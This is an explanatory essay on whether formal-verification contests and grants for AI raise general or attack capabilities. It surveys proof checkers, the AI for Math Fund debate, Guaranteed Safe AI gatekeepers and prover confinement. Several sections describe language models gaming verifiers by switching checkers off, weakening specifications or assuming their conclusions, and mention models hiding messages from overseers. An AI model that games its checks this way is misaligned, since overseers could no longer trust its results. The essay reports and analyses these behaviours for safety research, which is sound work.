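# Do formal verification challenges for AI spread dangerous capabilities?

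## What verification challenges reward

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a system meets a stated specification, under stated assumptions. It dates back to Alan Turing's work on programs but has stayed niche, because proving a program correct takes far more human labour than writing it. Language models are now reducing that labour. Verification challenges are prizes, competitions, bounties and open grant calls that funders use to speed this up, by rewarding progress on proofs, verified code, safe controllers or the finding of software flaws. Supporters expect them to make software and AI safer. Critics suspect that they mostly fund more capable AI, or that they give attackers useful knowledge. Who is right depends largely on what a winning entry contains.

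### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A specification states precisely, in a formal language, what a system must or must not do. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) divides a program's specification into a signature (the function's name and the types of its inputs and outputs) and a set of conditions on what the program may assume about its input and what must be true of its output. The code is the part that runs, and the proof formally demonstrates that the code meets the specification.

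A proof checker is a small deterministic program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it took an enormous search. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. Nobody has to trust whoever found the proof or follow its reasoning. This is a large part of the appeal for contest organisers, who can use the checker as the judge and grade an entry from an untrusted AI as easily as one from a professor.

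Verified coding, or vericoding, means having an AI write a program together with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. Bursuc and colleagues gave nine off-the-shelf language models files containing a specification and gaps for the code and proof. After a model filled the gaps, a script looked for cheating and the checker ran. If the checker rejected the file, the model received the error messages and could try again, with five attempts in total on most tasks. Counting a task as solved if any of the models succeeded, the success rates were 82% in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. Those figures date from September 2025, and newer models probably do better.

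The models wrote code easily but struggled with the proofs. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does most of the logic, and the author supplies hints such as invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop. In Lean, the author writes commands that guide the prover through the argument. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark built on classical algorithms, describes the obstacle as syntax in Dafny and Verus and as search in Lean.

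### A sorting function that sorts nothing

Suppose a contest asks for a verified sorting function, and the organisers specify that, for every input list, no item in the output may be larger than the one after it. An entrant submits a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. An empty list has no neighbouring items, so the program meets the specification for every input. The proof is valid and takes about a line, and the checker accepts it even though the program is useless.

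The organisers can repair the specification by adding "and contains the same items", so that an empty output fails for an input such as 3, 1, 2. But if "the same items" means only that every value in one list occurs somewhere in the other, a program can turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still pass. The specification must therefore require each value to appear in the output exactly as often as in the input. Even this version doesn't limit running time, so a program that tries every possible ordering until it finds a sorted one would win the prize.

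A proof is therefore only as good as its specification, and weak specifications occur outside toy cases too. Bursuc and colleagues read a small random sample of their successful solutions and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the intended task. Where a Dafny specification was weak, the models gave trivial solutions, which the checker correctly accepted. Bursuc and colleagues also had to screen for cruder tricks, such as inserting a keyword that switches the checker off or rewriting the goal so that anything satisfies it. Any contest that awards money based on a checker's verdict needs the same precautions, because its entrants have a financial incentive to get solutions past the checker.

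### Controllers, world models and gatekeepers

The safety of a power grid controller depends on how the grid responds, whereas a sorting function can be checked without considering its surroundings. Controller synthesis means computing a control policy that provably keeps a modelled system within safe limits. The model it uses is a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings.

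Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of what a specification looks like in this setting. Take the world model and compare what happens when the AI controller acts with what happens when it does nothing. Then require that

P(someone comes to harm with the controller acting, and would not have with it idle) < 10⁻⁴.

The proof shows that this bound holds in the model, but not necessarily in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues work out the simplest case. If a policy provably meets its specification over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 37%.

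A gatekeeper is a component that lets an AI's action through only if it is shown to meet a safety specification. Dalrymple originally proposed something more ambitious, a targeted AI that would understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. Large models would help build the world model, search for proofs and train an easily verified controller. A formally verified checker would then decide whether the controller could be deployed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 successor to Dalrymple's document, Ammann describes a more conventional arrangement for some applications, with a main controller, a monitor that runs alongside it and a backup controller, all certified as one system. She also notes that as AI takes over the proof search, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to read.

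### Four contest formats

In theorem proving, the simplest format, organisers publish mathematical statements and entrants send in proofs. In First Proof, which Harvard FAS describes, the organisers posted ten research problems and gave AI companies and the public a week to solve them. Language models together solved at least six. The organisers had no funding or formal grading process, and they found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet. They also could not always tell how much the AI had done alone and how much had needed guidance from mathematicians. A proof checker would have shown whether any solution in a formal language was correct, but not who wrote it.

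Contests in verified code require entrants to prove something about a program, and often to write the program as well. The tasks vary widely in size. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists benchmarks that range from supplying one missing assertion in a Dafny program, through generating code and proof from scratch, to completing proofs inside an existing code repository. The Rust standard library challenges, which offer rewards for proofs about code that ships with Rust, are of the last kind.

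The closest thing to a challenge for controllers behind a gatekeeper is Safeguarded AI, a grant programme from the British research funder ARIA. ARIA (2024) gave balancing electricity grids and optimising clinical trials as examples of where a gatekeeper might work. An entrant in this format has to produce a controller, as well as a world model and a safety specification if the organisers don't supply those.

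Exploit finding follows the same logic as verifying a program, although the entrant is trying to break it. An input that crashes a program disproves the claim "this program never crashes", and anyone can check the disproof by running the program on that input. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, which rewarded cyber reasoning systems that automatically find software vulnerabilities and, in this contest, also repair them.

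Some research agendas are also called challenges. *Grand Challenge 3*, from the University of Washington's Allen School, is a research agenda for verified computing. It names no prize and does not create the incentives of a contest.

### What an entry leaves behind

If someone properly wins the sorting contest using a language model, the work yields four products. The most visible is the verified artefact, a sorting function with its proof. The second is the specification, with its careful clause about counting, which the next team can reuse. The third is the tool or trained model that found the proof. The fourth is the data from the search, perhaps thousands of attempts, each labelled by whether the checker accepted it.

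The dispute over verification challenges is largely about the model and the search data they produce. A verified sorting function only sorts lists, but a model that has become good at finding invariants can be applied to other problems, and the search data can train another such model. The data is useful for training because a checker's verdict is a verifiable reward, a training signal that a program can compute reliably. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a loop in which one model translates informal mathematics into formal statements, a prover attempts to prove them, the checker confirms the successes, and the successful proofs are used to train the prover further. Failed attempts may be worth keeping too. Ammann wants proof infrastructure to preserve dead ends alongside successful paths. Her stated reason is provenance, a record of how each result came about, but the same record would make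 decent training material.

A contest's by-product sometimes outlasts what the contest asked for. In *Konwinski Prize* (2024), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, recalls watching this happen at Berkeley. The Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition in film recommendation, inspired his friend Matei Zaharia to create Apache Spark, a general-purpose system for processing large data sets.

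Sometimes the artefact or the specification is the sensitive part. In exploit finding, the artefact includes a working demonstration of a flaw, which is what an attacker wants. A detailed world model of a dangerous process may be hazardous to publish even if nobody proves anything about it.

### The K Prize as a contrast

Konwinski drew his own conclusion from the Netflix Prize and announced the K Prize in December 2024. The contest is a useful comparison because it pays directly for general coding ability. It offers $1 million to the first open-source AI that scores above 90% on a fresh version of SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether models can resolve real issues from software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. One of the contest's three stated aims is to advance AI in the open.

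The K Prize doesn't require entrants to prove anything. Its organisers collect the test set only after submissions close, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Later evidence supports this precaution. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that gains on that benchmark, a well-known version of the original SWE-bench, had come to reflect how much of it a model had seen in training. The K Prize rules also require open code and open weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Winners must therefore publish the trained model, one of the four products, whereas a verification challenge can, in principle, pay for the artefact and leave the model with its owner.

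*Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that the best entry would earn at least $50,000 whatever its score, and that the competition site Kaggle would lend computing power to small developers. About 616 teams entered the first round, according to *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025). The winner received the $50,000 despite a low score, and the $1 million prize was still on offer when Digital Watch published *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*.

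Low scores among small open models were a poor guide to where the field was heading. In July 2026 an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals and beat every human finalist (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). Contest puzzles differ from GitHub issues, so the two results are not directly comparable. But any verification challenge launched now comes when AI systems' general coding ability is already very high.

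### Three separate worries

People who object to verification challenges often run three worries together, and they come apart quite easily.

One worry about trained models and search data is capability spillover, in which work meant to improve safety or verification also raises general AI ability. Dalrymple and colleagues expect little spillover from a suitably restricted prover. They think an agent that deals only with a theorem prover, and sees only mathematics and computer science, would learn nothing significant about the wider world. However, their own training recipe assumes large language models as the starting point, and a prover built that way would inherit whatever the base model knew. Benchmark results from Bursuc and colleagues show the reverse effect, with general AI progress improving proof skill. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where the model only has to verify existing code,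 the best single model went from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later. The models they tested were general ones with no special training in verification. These results cannot show whether better proof skill improves other abilities.

Another worry is that attackers may learn something specific, such as a flaw in a widely used library or a method for finding flaws of that type. This can happen without any rise in general ability. Conversely, a number theory contest may produce a much stronger prover without revealing anything about a particular target.

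The remaining worry is that a contest draws people and money into capability work, which can happen even if no entry succeeds. Konwinski was open that this was the point of his prize, telling Albergotti that the target was to "get people to stay up late" working on the problem. The K Prize had 616 teams working on AI coding, and nearly all of them did not win the top award. A verification challenge recruits in the same way, and how much that matters depends on what its entrants would otherwise have been doing.

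Organisers can keep a winning model private, and they can report every flaw to the software's maintainers instead of publishing it. Each precaution addresses only one worry, and neither affects how many people the prize money attracts.

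## The positions for and against such challenges

Most of the public argument about funding this work has taken place in comment threads and a few talks, among people who already agree that advanced AI could be dangerous. Some think the money mainly makes AI more capable. Others accept gains in capability in order to get systems they can trust. Still others like formal verification but doubt that it can deliver the safety its advocates promise, so they see little benefit to outweigh any spillover into capabilities.

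### The AI for Math Fund

In December 2024 Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that advises donors, and the trading firm XTX Markets announced the AI for Math Fund, with $9.2 million for AI tools in mathematics. They invited proposals for software that finds proofs, writes verifiable code or translates informal mathematics into formal statements (autoformalisation). Datasets, textbooks and riskier research ideas also qualified. Each grant could be up to $1 million over 24 months.

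The announcement started an argument on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter questioned whether anyone should want to advance AI for maths. A defender answered that Guaranteed Safe AI, the programme of proving AI systems safe relative to a world model, depends on such tools, as do many alignment agendas that don't build on today's training methods. The defender granted that every advance in AI ability carries some risk, but thought this one was better than most and asked for a more specific account of the harm.

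One concern is that better mathematical AI might improve automated machine-learning research and so bring forward an intelligence explosion, a runaway loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The reply is that this is plausible, but that programming ability has the same effect and is "actually a bigger deal".

The fund's own list of projects weakens that answer, because it includes the synthesis of verifiable code. A system that gets better at writing verified programs gets better at programming in at least some respects, so it would be wrong to treat mathematics as the harmless alternative. Even if programming does pose the greater risk, that doesn't show that the smaller risk is worth taking.

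Another commenter called Guaranteed Safe AI so speculative that it barely counted as a reason, and said "this kind of prize" would draw many mathematically minded people into thinking about AI capabilities. The commenter expected most of them to push ahead without reflection, but also wondered whether the fund would do more than slightly speed up something that Google DeepMind would finish anyway.

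The fund makes grants, however. Constantin (2024), in *AI for Math Fund announcement*, passed the call on to users of the proof system Metamath as a "grant opportunity". This matters for the recruitment worry because a grant-maker reads proposals first and can turn away anyone who seems careless, whereas a prize attracts people whom the organisers never chose and mostly never pay, as the K Prize did. But grants pay for tools and datasets whether or not the project succeeds, so more of the money produces things that other people can reuse.

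Nobody in the thread directly answered the point about recruitment, but the fund's later record offers some evidence. In *AI for Math fund projects*, Morrison (2025) counted at least 17 of the first 29 awards that mention Lean in their abstracts. Nearly all of the Lean projects included people who already had accounts on the Lean community's chat server, so much of the money seems to have gone to people who were already doing formal mathematics. But in 2026 the fund also began placing students in its project teams for ten weeks over the summer, with stipends of $20,000 to $30,000, and a scheme like that is meant to bring new people into AI for mathematics.

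The defender did contest the charge of speculation, arguing that every technology is speculative while people are still developing it and that engineers already use closely related methods for assurance. The defender also challenged critics to name a less speculative plan for superintelligent AI, and scornfully listed some rivals: stopping everyone forever, hoping that AI never gets much smarter than people, and trusting AI systems to supervise each other. The scorn may be fair, but even if every plan is speculative, it doesn't follow that this one is worth its side effects.

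The thread ended by discussing whether safety guarantees should come before AI capabilities. A critic preferred to build the guarantees now and plug AI capabilities into them "once they arise anyway". A reply said that this is exactly the aim, and that building such guarantees itself requires some non-trivial advances in AI. Another comment told the critic to read "the current programme thesis", probably ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024). That thesis explains how guarantees could make society more resilient to rogue AI. It also promises "key superhuman capabilities for managing cyber-physical systems", such as power grids, which would confirm the concerns of a reader worried about capabilities.

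Both sides are partly right about the order in which the work should be done. Provers have to improve before anyone can prove much about a large system, but specification languages, proof checkers and modelling tools can be developed before then. A funder who took the critic's advice could fund only those.

### Reasoning ability as a stated aim

Critics can cite the fund's own backers for the claim that it might improve AI in general. Tom Kalil, the chief executive of Renaissance Philanthropy, said that combining AI and mathematics could advance fundamental mathematics, verifiable code and "the reasoning capability of AI systems". Better reasoning is an added benefit for somebody who wants new theorems, but the main drawback for somebody worried about automated AI research.

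One early grant fits the worry closely. The University of Cambridge reports that it went to Jamie Vicary and Pietro Liò for new neural network architectures based on category theory and sheaf theory, two abstract branches of mathematics. If such an architecture worked, it could be useful well outside mathematics. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, the fund requires open access to the code, datasets and research outputs from its 2026 round, and its smaller seed grants can pay for datasets to train AI systems on mathematical tasks. Open access means that no company can take these tools away from mathematicians, but it also makes them available to every AI developer.

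Nora Ammann, who worked on the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, replies to these objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that AI capable of formal methods does not imply a sudden take-off, because AI systems already had similar abilities, such as strong programming assistance and steady progress on mathematics benchmarks, and no take-off had followed. This is good evidence against the idea that formal methods alone would trigger a take-off. It is much weaker evidence against the LessWrong critic's more modest claim that better mathematical AI might bring one forward, because a small acceleration would not be visible until late.

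### An agent that sees only proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues offer the most careful argument that AI's ability to write proofs can grow safely. They claim that an AI could take over much of the specialised work of proving, at a near-expert level, without reaching ASL-4 on the AI company Anthropic's scale of AI Safety Levels. ASL-4 and above roughly correspond to human-level and superhuman systems.

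They support the claim by describing an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and has read only mathematics and computer science. It can only add to a library of formal facts, and it never learns to communicate with people beyond formalising statements, reasoning about them and developing related theories. They argue that this agent has limited potential for power-seeking (trying to gain resources or influence that nobody gave it) because it knows little about the outside world and can't meaningfully act on it.

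Computer science is an odd subject to treat as harmless, though, because its literature covers operating systems, network protocols, software exploits and the training of neural networks. The LessWrong critics were worried about automated machine-learning research, and an agent that had read all of computer science would have read all of that field too. Even though it would know nothing about cooking, politics or virology, it would be well informed about how to build its own successor.

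The way the agent is built poses a risk beyond any the prover inherits from its base model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to begin with an ASL-3 system that indexes the existing literature, and they define ASL-3 systems as those that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. The project therefore needs a fairly dangerous general system to produce a confined one. The general system may exist anyway, in which case using it for this adds little risk.

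If the confinement argument works, the prover itself is unlikely to seize anything. But a team that discovers a better way to train a prover can publish it, and others can try it on models that nobody confines. Whether the gains would carry over is an empirical question. Contests so far haven't required confinement, and First Proof took solutions from general language models. A funder who relies on the confinement argument would have to write a confinement requirement into the rules.

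### Infrastructure that withstands attack

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, argues in a comment under Ammann's reply that as AI systems grow more powerful, they are likely to find and exploit every security hole. A complex system without a proof of its safety properties is therefore, in his view, very likely to be unsafe. This argument doesn't depend on keeping the prover ignorant. He thinks computer scientists have put up with sloppy engineering since Turing's first proofs about programs in 1949, and he blames a 1979 article against formal methods for setting the field back by decades.

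His remedy is a gatekeeper that accepts a language model's solution only if it comes with a valid proof. Checking a proof takes little compute, so the scheme can work even if the model is very capable and quite untrustworthy.

Omohundro also has a reason to accept some spillover. Governments could regulate dangerous AI if it required trillion-dollar data centres, but he points to DeepSeek's R1 model and to small models with strong mathematical reasoning as signs that even systems running on phones may be able to do harm. If that is right, nobody can control who has capable AI, and the remaining option is to harden what it could attack. A slightly better prover would then add little danger and greatly increase the supply of hardened systems. This argument is weak on timing, because attackers can use a better model on the day it comes out, while operators have to replace old infrastructure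 piece by piece.

Supporters promise some near-term benefits. Dalrymple and colleagues list tasks that need no elaborate world model, such as building a machine that provably nobody can log into without the right credentials, or AI chips that provably stop working outside a set region or after a set time. They also draw a parallel with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is an encouraging sign that theory can improve safety, although the bridges didn't have to withstand deliberate attacks.

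Ammann adds that the same method would help people who don't trust each other. Two rival developers could each check a proof that a computing cluster had stayed below an agreed limit on training, without revealing anything else. Evaluations by testers can't easily do this, because each rival would have to trust the tester or see the other's model.

### Pressing on because time is short

At least one supporter had conceded the dual-use concern outright by early 2026. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, an agenda published on LessWrong, starts from the view that alignment may be impossible and that people will need ways to audit the output of useful but untrusted models. Formal verification offers such an audit for code, and language models are making proofs easier to produce. The agenda calls for better benchmarks, verifiers that resist hacking, models trained to write secure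 programs, and hackathons with cash prizes.

Some of its items seem to support the critics' argument. It calls formal-methods tasks "phenomenal for RL" (reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards) because they offer rewards that are easy to verify. One sub-problem makes capability spillover a research goal, since it aims to use formal tools to improve a model's logical ability even where the model's final task is informal and nobody can specify it.

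A commenter asked whether the programme might be counterproductive, because it could make potentially misaligned agents better at coding and so more capable in general. The author shared this concern but was also "a bit defeatist" about timelines. The author's loose intuition was that AI would become superhuman at software engineering in less than two years, maybe much less, and that it was unclear whether AI would be any good at formal methods by then. The author therefore thought one may as well push for formal methods, to keep some possibility of control, but added that this could be disastrously wrong and invited counterarguments.

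The answer holds only if superhuman coding will arrive soon whatever verification researchers do, and formal methods will lag behind without a push. If the first condition is false, the researchers are helping to cause superhuman coding, and if the second is false, the push adds nothing. The first has held up fairly well, given OpenAI's win at the AtCoder finals within months. The second looks shakier because general models got much better at the older Dafny tasks without special training in verification, so at least the easier kinds of proof seem to improve along with other capabilities. Large proofs about real code repositories may be different, in which case the argument would support funding those in particular.

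The form of the argument is also uncomfortable. "It is coming anyway" can justify nearly any capability work, and each person who acts on that claim makes it a little truer. The argument is better with a reason to think that this particular work changes the order in which developments arrive, and the author did offer one.

The agenda says that better tools for writing specifications probably have to come before anything else becomes practical, and that nobody has even remotely solved the problem. Another commenter thought the problem was worse than that. Formalising splits the question "is this safe?" into whether the conclusion follows from the specification, which a machine can check, and whether the specification matches the world, which perhaps no formal system can ever check from the inside. The commenter argued that better tools only move the problem without solving it. The author agreed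 with all of these points.

### What a proof about a model is worth

Sceptics think verification achieves too little. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a testing library called Hypothesis that he says about a million developers use, wants formal verification in the portfolio of safety research but objects to exaggerated claims about it. He distinguishes the properties that people want, the specification that should ensure them, the implementation, and physical reality, and he finds a substantial gap between each and the next.

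He first argues against trying to prove things about a neural network directly. Even a small model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The parameters are also floating-point numbers, which computers round, so a proof that treats them as exact real numbers does not apply to the machine. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that Guaranteed Safe AI proves things about a system's outputs relative to a world model, rather than about the network itself. This fully answers the objection to the programme, but it means the guarantees depend entirely on the world model.

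Hatfield-Dodds objects that somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He thinks the proof therefore moves the problem without solving it, and that asking directly what could go wrong would be a better use of the effort. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines that provably make only safe sequences. He says that proving a sequence harmless to people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

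Supporters have given two different answers about the DNA machine. Omohundro says a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably refuse all others. He says he never proposed that a computer should work out which sequences are safe. His approach needs no new microbiology, only correct software and tamper-resistant hardware. Ammann's proposal is more ambitious. A computer would simulate how each protein that a virus codes for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. If none of the viral proteins can help the virus get in, the virus can't infect anyone. The method would err on the side of safety, wrongly rejecting some useful gene therapies. But it would also identify every fragment with significant potential for getting into human cells, and a bioterrorist would want that list.

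Ammann calls such models sound overapproximations. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be true without being exact, and a proof built on it remains valid. She mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers represented it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. She admits that nobody certified the error of that approximation. She would rely on a monitor and a backup controller to catch departures from the model.

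Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that the idea of sound approximations tight enough to be useful is "risible". He thought runtime monitoring was excellent, but asked why anyone would need it if they believed they had a guarantee. He also said that advocates present the method as suited to closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but argue for its importance by saying the world needs rigorous guarantees for near-future AI. He called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA and others were already funding projects that would test it.

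His remark about the monitor is slightly hasty. Aircraft have backups even for parts that engineers have analysed thoroughly, and engineers can use a proof's stated assumptions to decide what the monitor should watch. But he is right about the shift. Ammann rules out chatbots and anything that depends on what individual people do, and recommends power grids and supply chains. A commenter asked her what fraction of economically valuable work would fit within those limits, but nobody in the thread gave a number. That fraction is a fair measure of how much spillover the programme could justify.

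### Dickson's critique, and what contests pay for

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* illustrates the same gap with the Perseverance Mars lander. Verification covered whether the onboard software ran correctly, but not the physical landing, or even whether a defective transistor might make the computer fail. Dickson expects proofs about AI to have similar limits, relying on severely simplified models of the world, needing detailed data on its starting conditions, and holding for short periods at best. He also doubts that anyone could confirm that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or secret backdoor.

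Ammann's answer to the worry about short periods is to add a backup controller. The proof then only has to show that, over the next couple of steps, the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover, not that the main controller will stay safe indefinitely. This works well for a power grid that has a safe fallback state. Starting conditions also matter less, because a model that predicts only upper limits doesn't need exact inputs. To address the question of the right machine, she suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which somebody also has to build and trust.

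Dickson's most damaging criticism for contest organisers is that many of the greatest challenges come before theorem proving, in modelling and specification. He accepts that AI is likely to help with the proving, but argues that if the earlier work needs superintelligent help, that help will arrive too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up modelling much as they have sped up programming, by suggesting parts of a model and producing counterexamples that expose its gaps, with people still reading the result.

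They disagree about timing, but they and the Scalable Formal Oversight agenda agree about where the shortage lies. Yet a typical verification challenge supplies the specification and pays for the proof. Proofs are the easiest part to judge, but they are also where AI is improving fastest and where the training data comes from. A contest designed this way risks paying for the work with the most spillover and the least safety value. Dalrymple's former grant programme at ARIA moved towards tooling and cybersecurity in May 2026, and at least the tooling addresses this complaint.

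Smaller projects have drawn the same doubt. When Rajarshi, of the University of Bonn, sought support for people to write formal proofs as training data, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum couldn't see why this was good for AI safety and asked what an AI that produces Lean proofs would be used for. The most obvious answer is software security, but commenters on Ammann's post disagreed about whether that counts as AI safety. One said that better security would be great but isn't really a safety agenda. Another replied that AI companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that a developer's caution does little good if whoever steals the model is careless.

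### Whether a simple loop defeats confinement

Hatfield-Dodds also questions the proposal to build verified tools instead of general AI agents. He broadly favours the tools, but doubts that hand-written software can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks that as soon as someone releases a tool, someone else will ask it which action would be best and have it express the answer as commands for a robot, leaving only a "trivial for-loop" between the tool and an agent.

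If he is right, the confined prover of Dalrymple and colleagues may be in trouble, because it is a tool of just this kind. Suppose the prover really knows nothing but mathematics and computer science. It can't say what a robot should do, because it has never heard of the robot. The user has to supply a world model M that gives the state reached from a starting state s₀ after a series of actions, along with a set G of states that the user wants. The user can then ask for a constructive proof that

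there exist actions a₁, …, aₙ such that M(s₀, a₁, …, aₙ) is in G.

A constructive proof that something exists has to produce the thing, so a constructive proof that a plan exists contains the plan. A short program can carry out the first action, read the new state and call the prover again. Together, the program and the prover form an agent, even though the prover contains no knowledge of the world.

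The loop therefore defeats one step of the confinement argument, because a prover that knows little can still do a lot if somebody else describes the world to it. How much it can do depends on how good the description is, which puts the sceptics' points in tension. If world models of physical and biological systems are as hopeless as Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson say, a loop around a confined prover will control robots badly and be useless for virology. Good world models would make the loop more dangerous, but they would also make proofs of safety more valuable.

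Software is the exception, because a program's source code and the rules of its language together form a nearly exact model of what the program does, and attackers often have the code. If G is the set of states in which an outsider can read the passwords, the proof contains an attack. Confinement therefore offers little protection for software, which is the subject of most verification contests.

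Omohundro accepts that turning a tool into an agent is trivial, and says this is why the gatekeepers have to be in place. Ammann would also restrict the prover's output. If the system must prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter pointed out that response times and energy use could leak more. These measures protect people against a model that hides messages in its answers, but not against an owner who wants the attack and has stated the problem correctly.

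The general language models that people actually enter in contests have no confinement for the loop to break. They already know about robots, and developers routinely run them in loops.

### Five points of disagreement

The positions differ on five questions of fact, and a person's view of a particular contest should depend on the answers.

| Crux | Grounds for worry | Grounds for going ahead | Evidence that would help |
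|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer: does proof skill carry over to general reasoning and coding? | Backers of the AI for Math Fund name better AI reasoning as a benefit, and better reasoning could speed up AI research. | A prover that sees only formal facts may gain little outside them. | Tests of the same model on unrelated tasks before and after training on proofs |
| Counterfactual contribution: what does a contest add? | Money and attention draw mathematicians into capability work. | Strong coding AI is coming anyway, while formal methods may lag without support. | What entrants and AI companies were doing before the contest, and what they did next |
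| Exploit knowledge: do attackers learn something they can use? | A proof that a program can reach a forbidden state may contain a working attack. | Organisers can report flaws to maintainers before anyone publishes them. | Cases in which attackers used a flaw or a tool from a contest |
| Hazard models: does a formal description of a dangerous system show how to cause harm? | A model that flags dangerous DNA fragments is also a list of them. | Many specifications, such as a list of permitted sequences, reveal little. | How much sensitive detail a useful safety proof needs |
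| Balance of offence and defence: who gains more from cheap proofs? | Attackers can use new tools at once, and old systems stay unverified for years. | Verified software could remove whole classes of flaws for good. | How fast operators adopt verified code, compared with how fast attacks improve |

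## Whether proof skill carries over to general reasoning and coding

The proof checker that grades contest entries can also be used to train a model, which is the source of much of the worry about capability spillover. The effects of funding a verification contest are fairly contained if such training improves only proofs, but the LessWrong critics of the AI for Math Fund have a much stronger case if it also improves programming and plain-language reasoning. Several teams have trained models this way since 2025 and have mostly tested them on more proofs.

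### How a checker trains a model

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe the method in detail. Their prover, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes proofs in Lean. In each round of reinforcement learning it gets 256 statements and writes 32 proofs for each. Lean checks them all, and the training program gives a reward of 1 to a proof that Lean accepts and 0 to any other. It then compares the 32 attempts at the same statement with one another. Leaving out a scaling factor, attempt i receives the score

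Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₃₂) / 32,

where r is the reward. Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and attempts with a negative score less likely. If 4 of the 32 proofs succeed, the average reward is 1/8, so each success scores 7/8 and each failure −1/8. If all 32 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that statement. The same happens if all 32 succeed.

The statements therefore have to be hard but within reach, and they have to get harder as the model improves. Ren and colleagues produce such statements by breaking theorems into pieces. A general language model, DeepSeek-V3, works through a theorem in plain language and writes an outline in Lean with a gap in place of each step's proof. A much smaller prover then tries to fill the gaps. If it fills them all, the pieces together prove a theorem that it could not prove in one go. The steps also serve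 as practice statements. Between versions, the model retries the problems it failed, and each new successful proof joins the training data.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, used a related technique. According to Ren and colleagues, it generated variations of the problem it was trying to solve and trained on them. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) notes that AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

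An all-or-nothing reward wastes most of the effort on hard tasks, because a proof that is one step short earns as little as gibberish. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give partial credit instead. A program verifier splits a specification into separate claims, called proof obligations, and reports which of them it could not prove. The reward is a weighted average of the fraction proved in each category. When a model writes both code and proof, a postcondition (what must be true of the output) has weight 1 and a safety condition, such as staying inside the bounds of an array, has weight 0.5. Suppose a task has two postconditions and four safety conditions, and an attempt fails on one postcondition only. Its score is

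(1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 4/4) / (1 + 0.5) = 2/3,

where an all-or-nothing reward would be zero.

Training with partial credit raised the success rate at writing code with its proof from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of verified Dafny programs. With an all-or-nothing reward and otherwise identical settings, the rate reached only 71.0%. Fine-tuning on reference proofs, in which the model learns to imitate correct examples, lowered the rate from 66.1% to 53.2%.

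### What a model can and cannot fake

Models that write code are usually rewarded in training for passing unit tests. These tests try only a handful of inputs, so a model can pass with a program that is wrong on every other input. If the tests for a sorting function use ten lists, a program that stores the ten right answers earns the full reward. No checker will accept a proof that this program sorts every list, because no such proof exists.

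Training also has to guard against the cruder tricks that contest organisers screen for: changing the specification and telling the verifier to assume what it should prove. Ma and colleagues run an audit that overrules the verifier in both cases, so that cheating scores lower than an honest failure. A complete proof of the unaltered specification scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial attempt scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model changed the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that assumes its conclusion scores at most −2. Ma and colleagues also fix the list of obligations before the model starts, so that it can't earn credit for adding trivial claims, such as the loop invariant "true".

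Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) take a simpler approach in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. They freeze the file up to and including the theorem to be proved, and use a separate tool to reject any proof that has gaps or relies on unapproved axioms.

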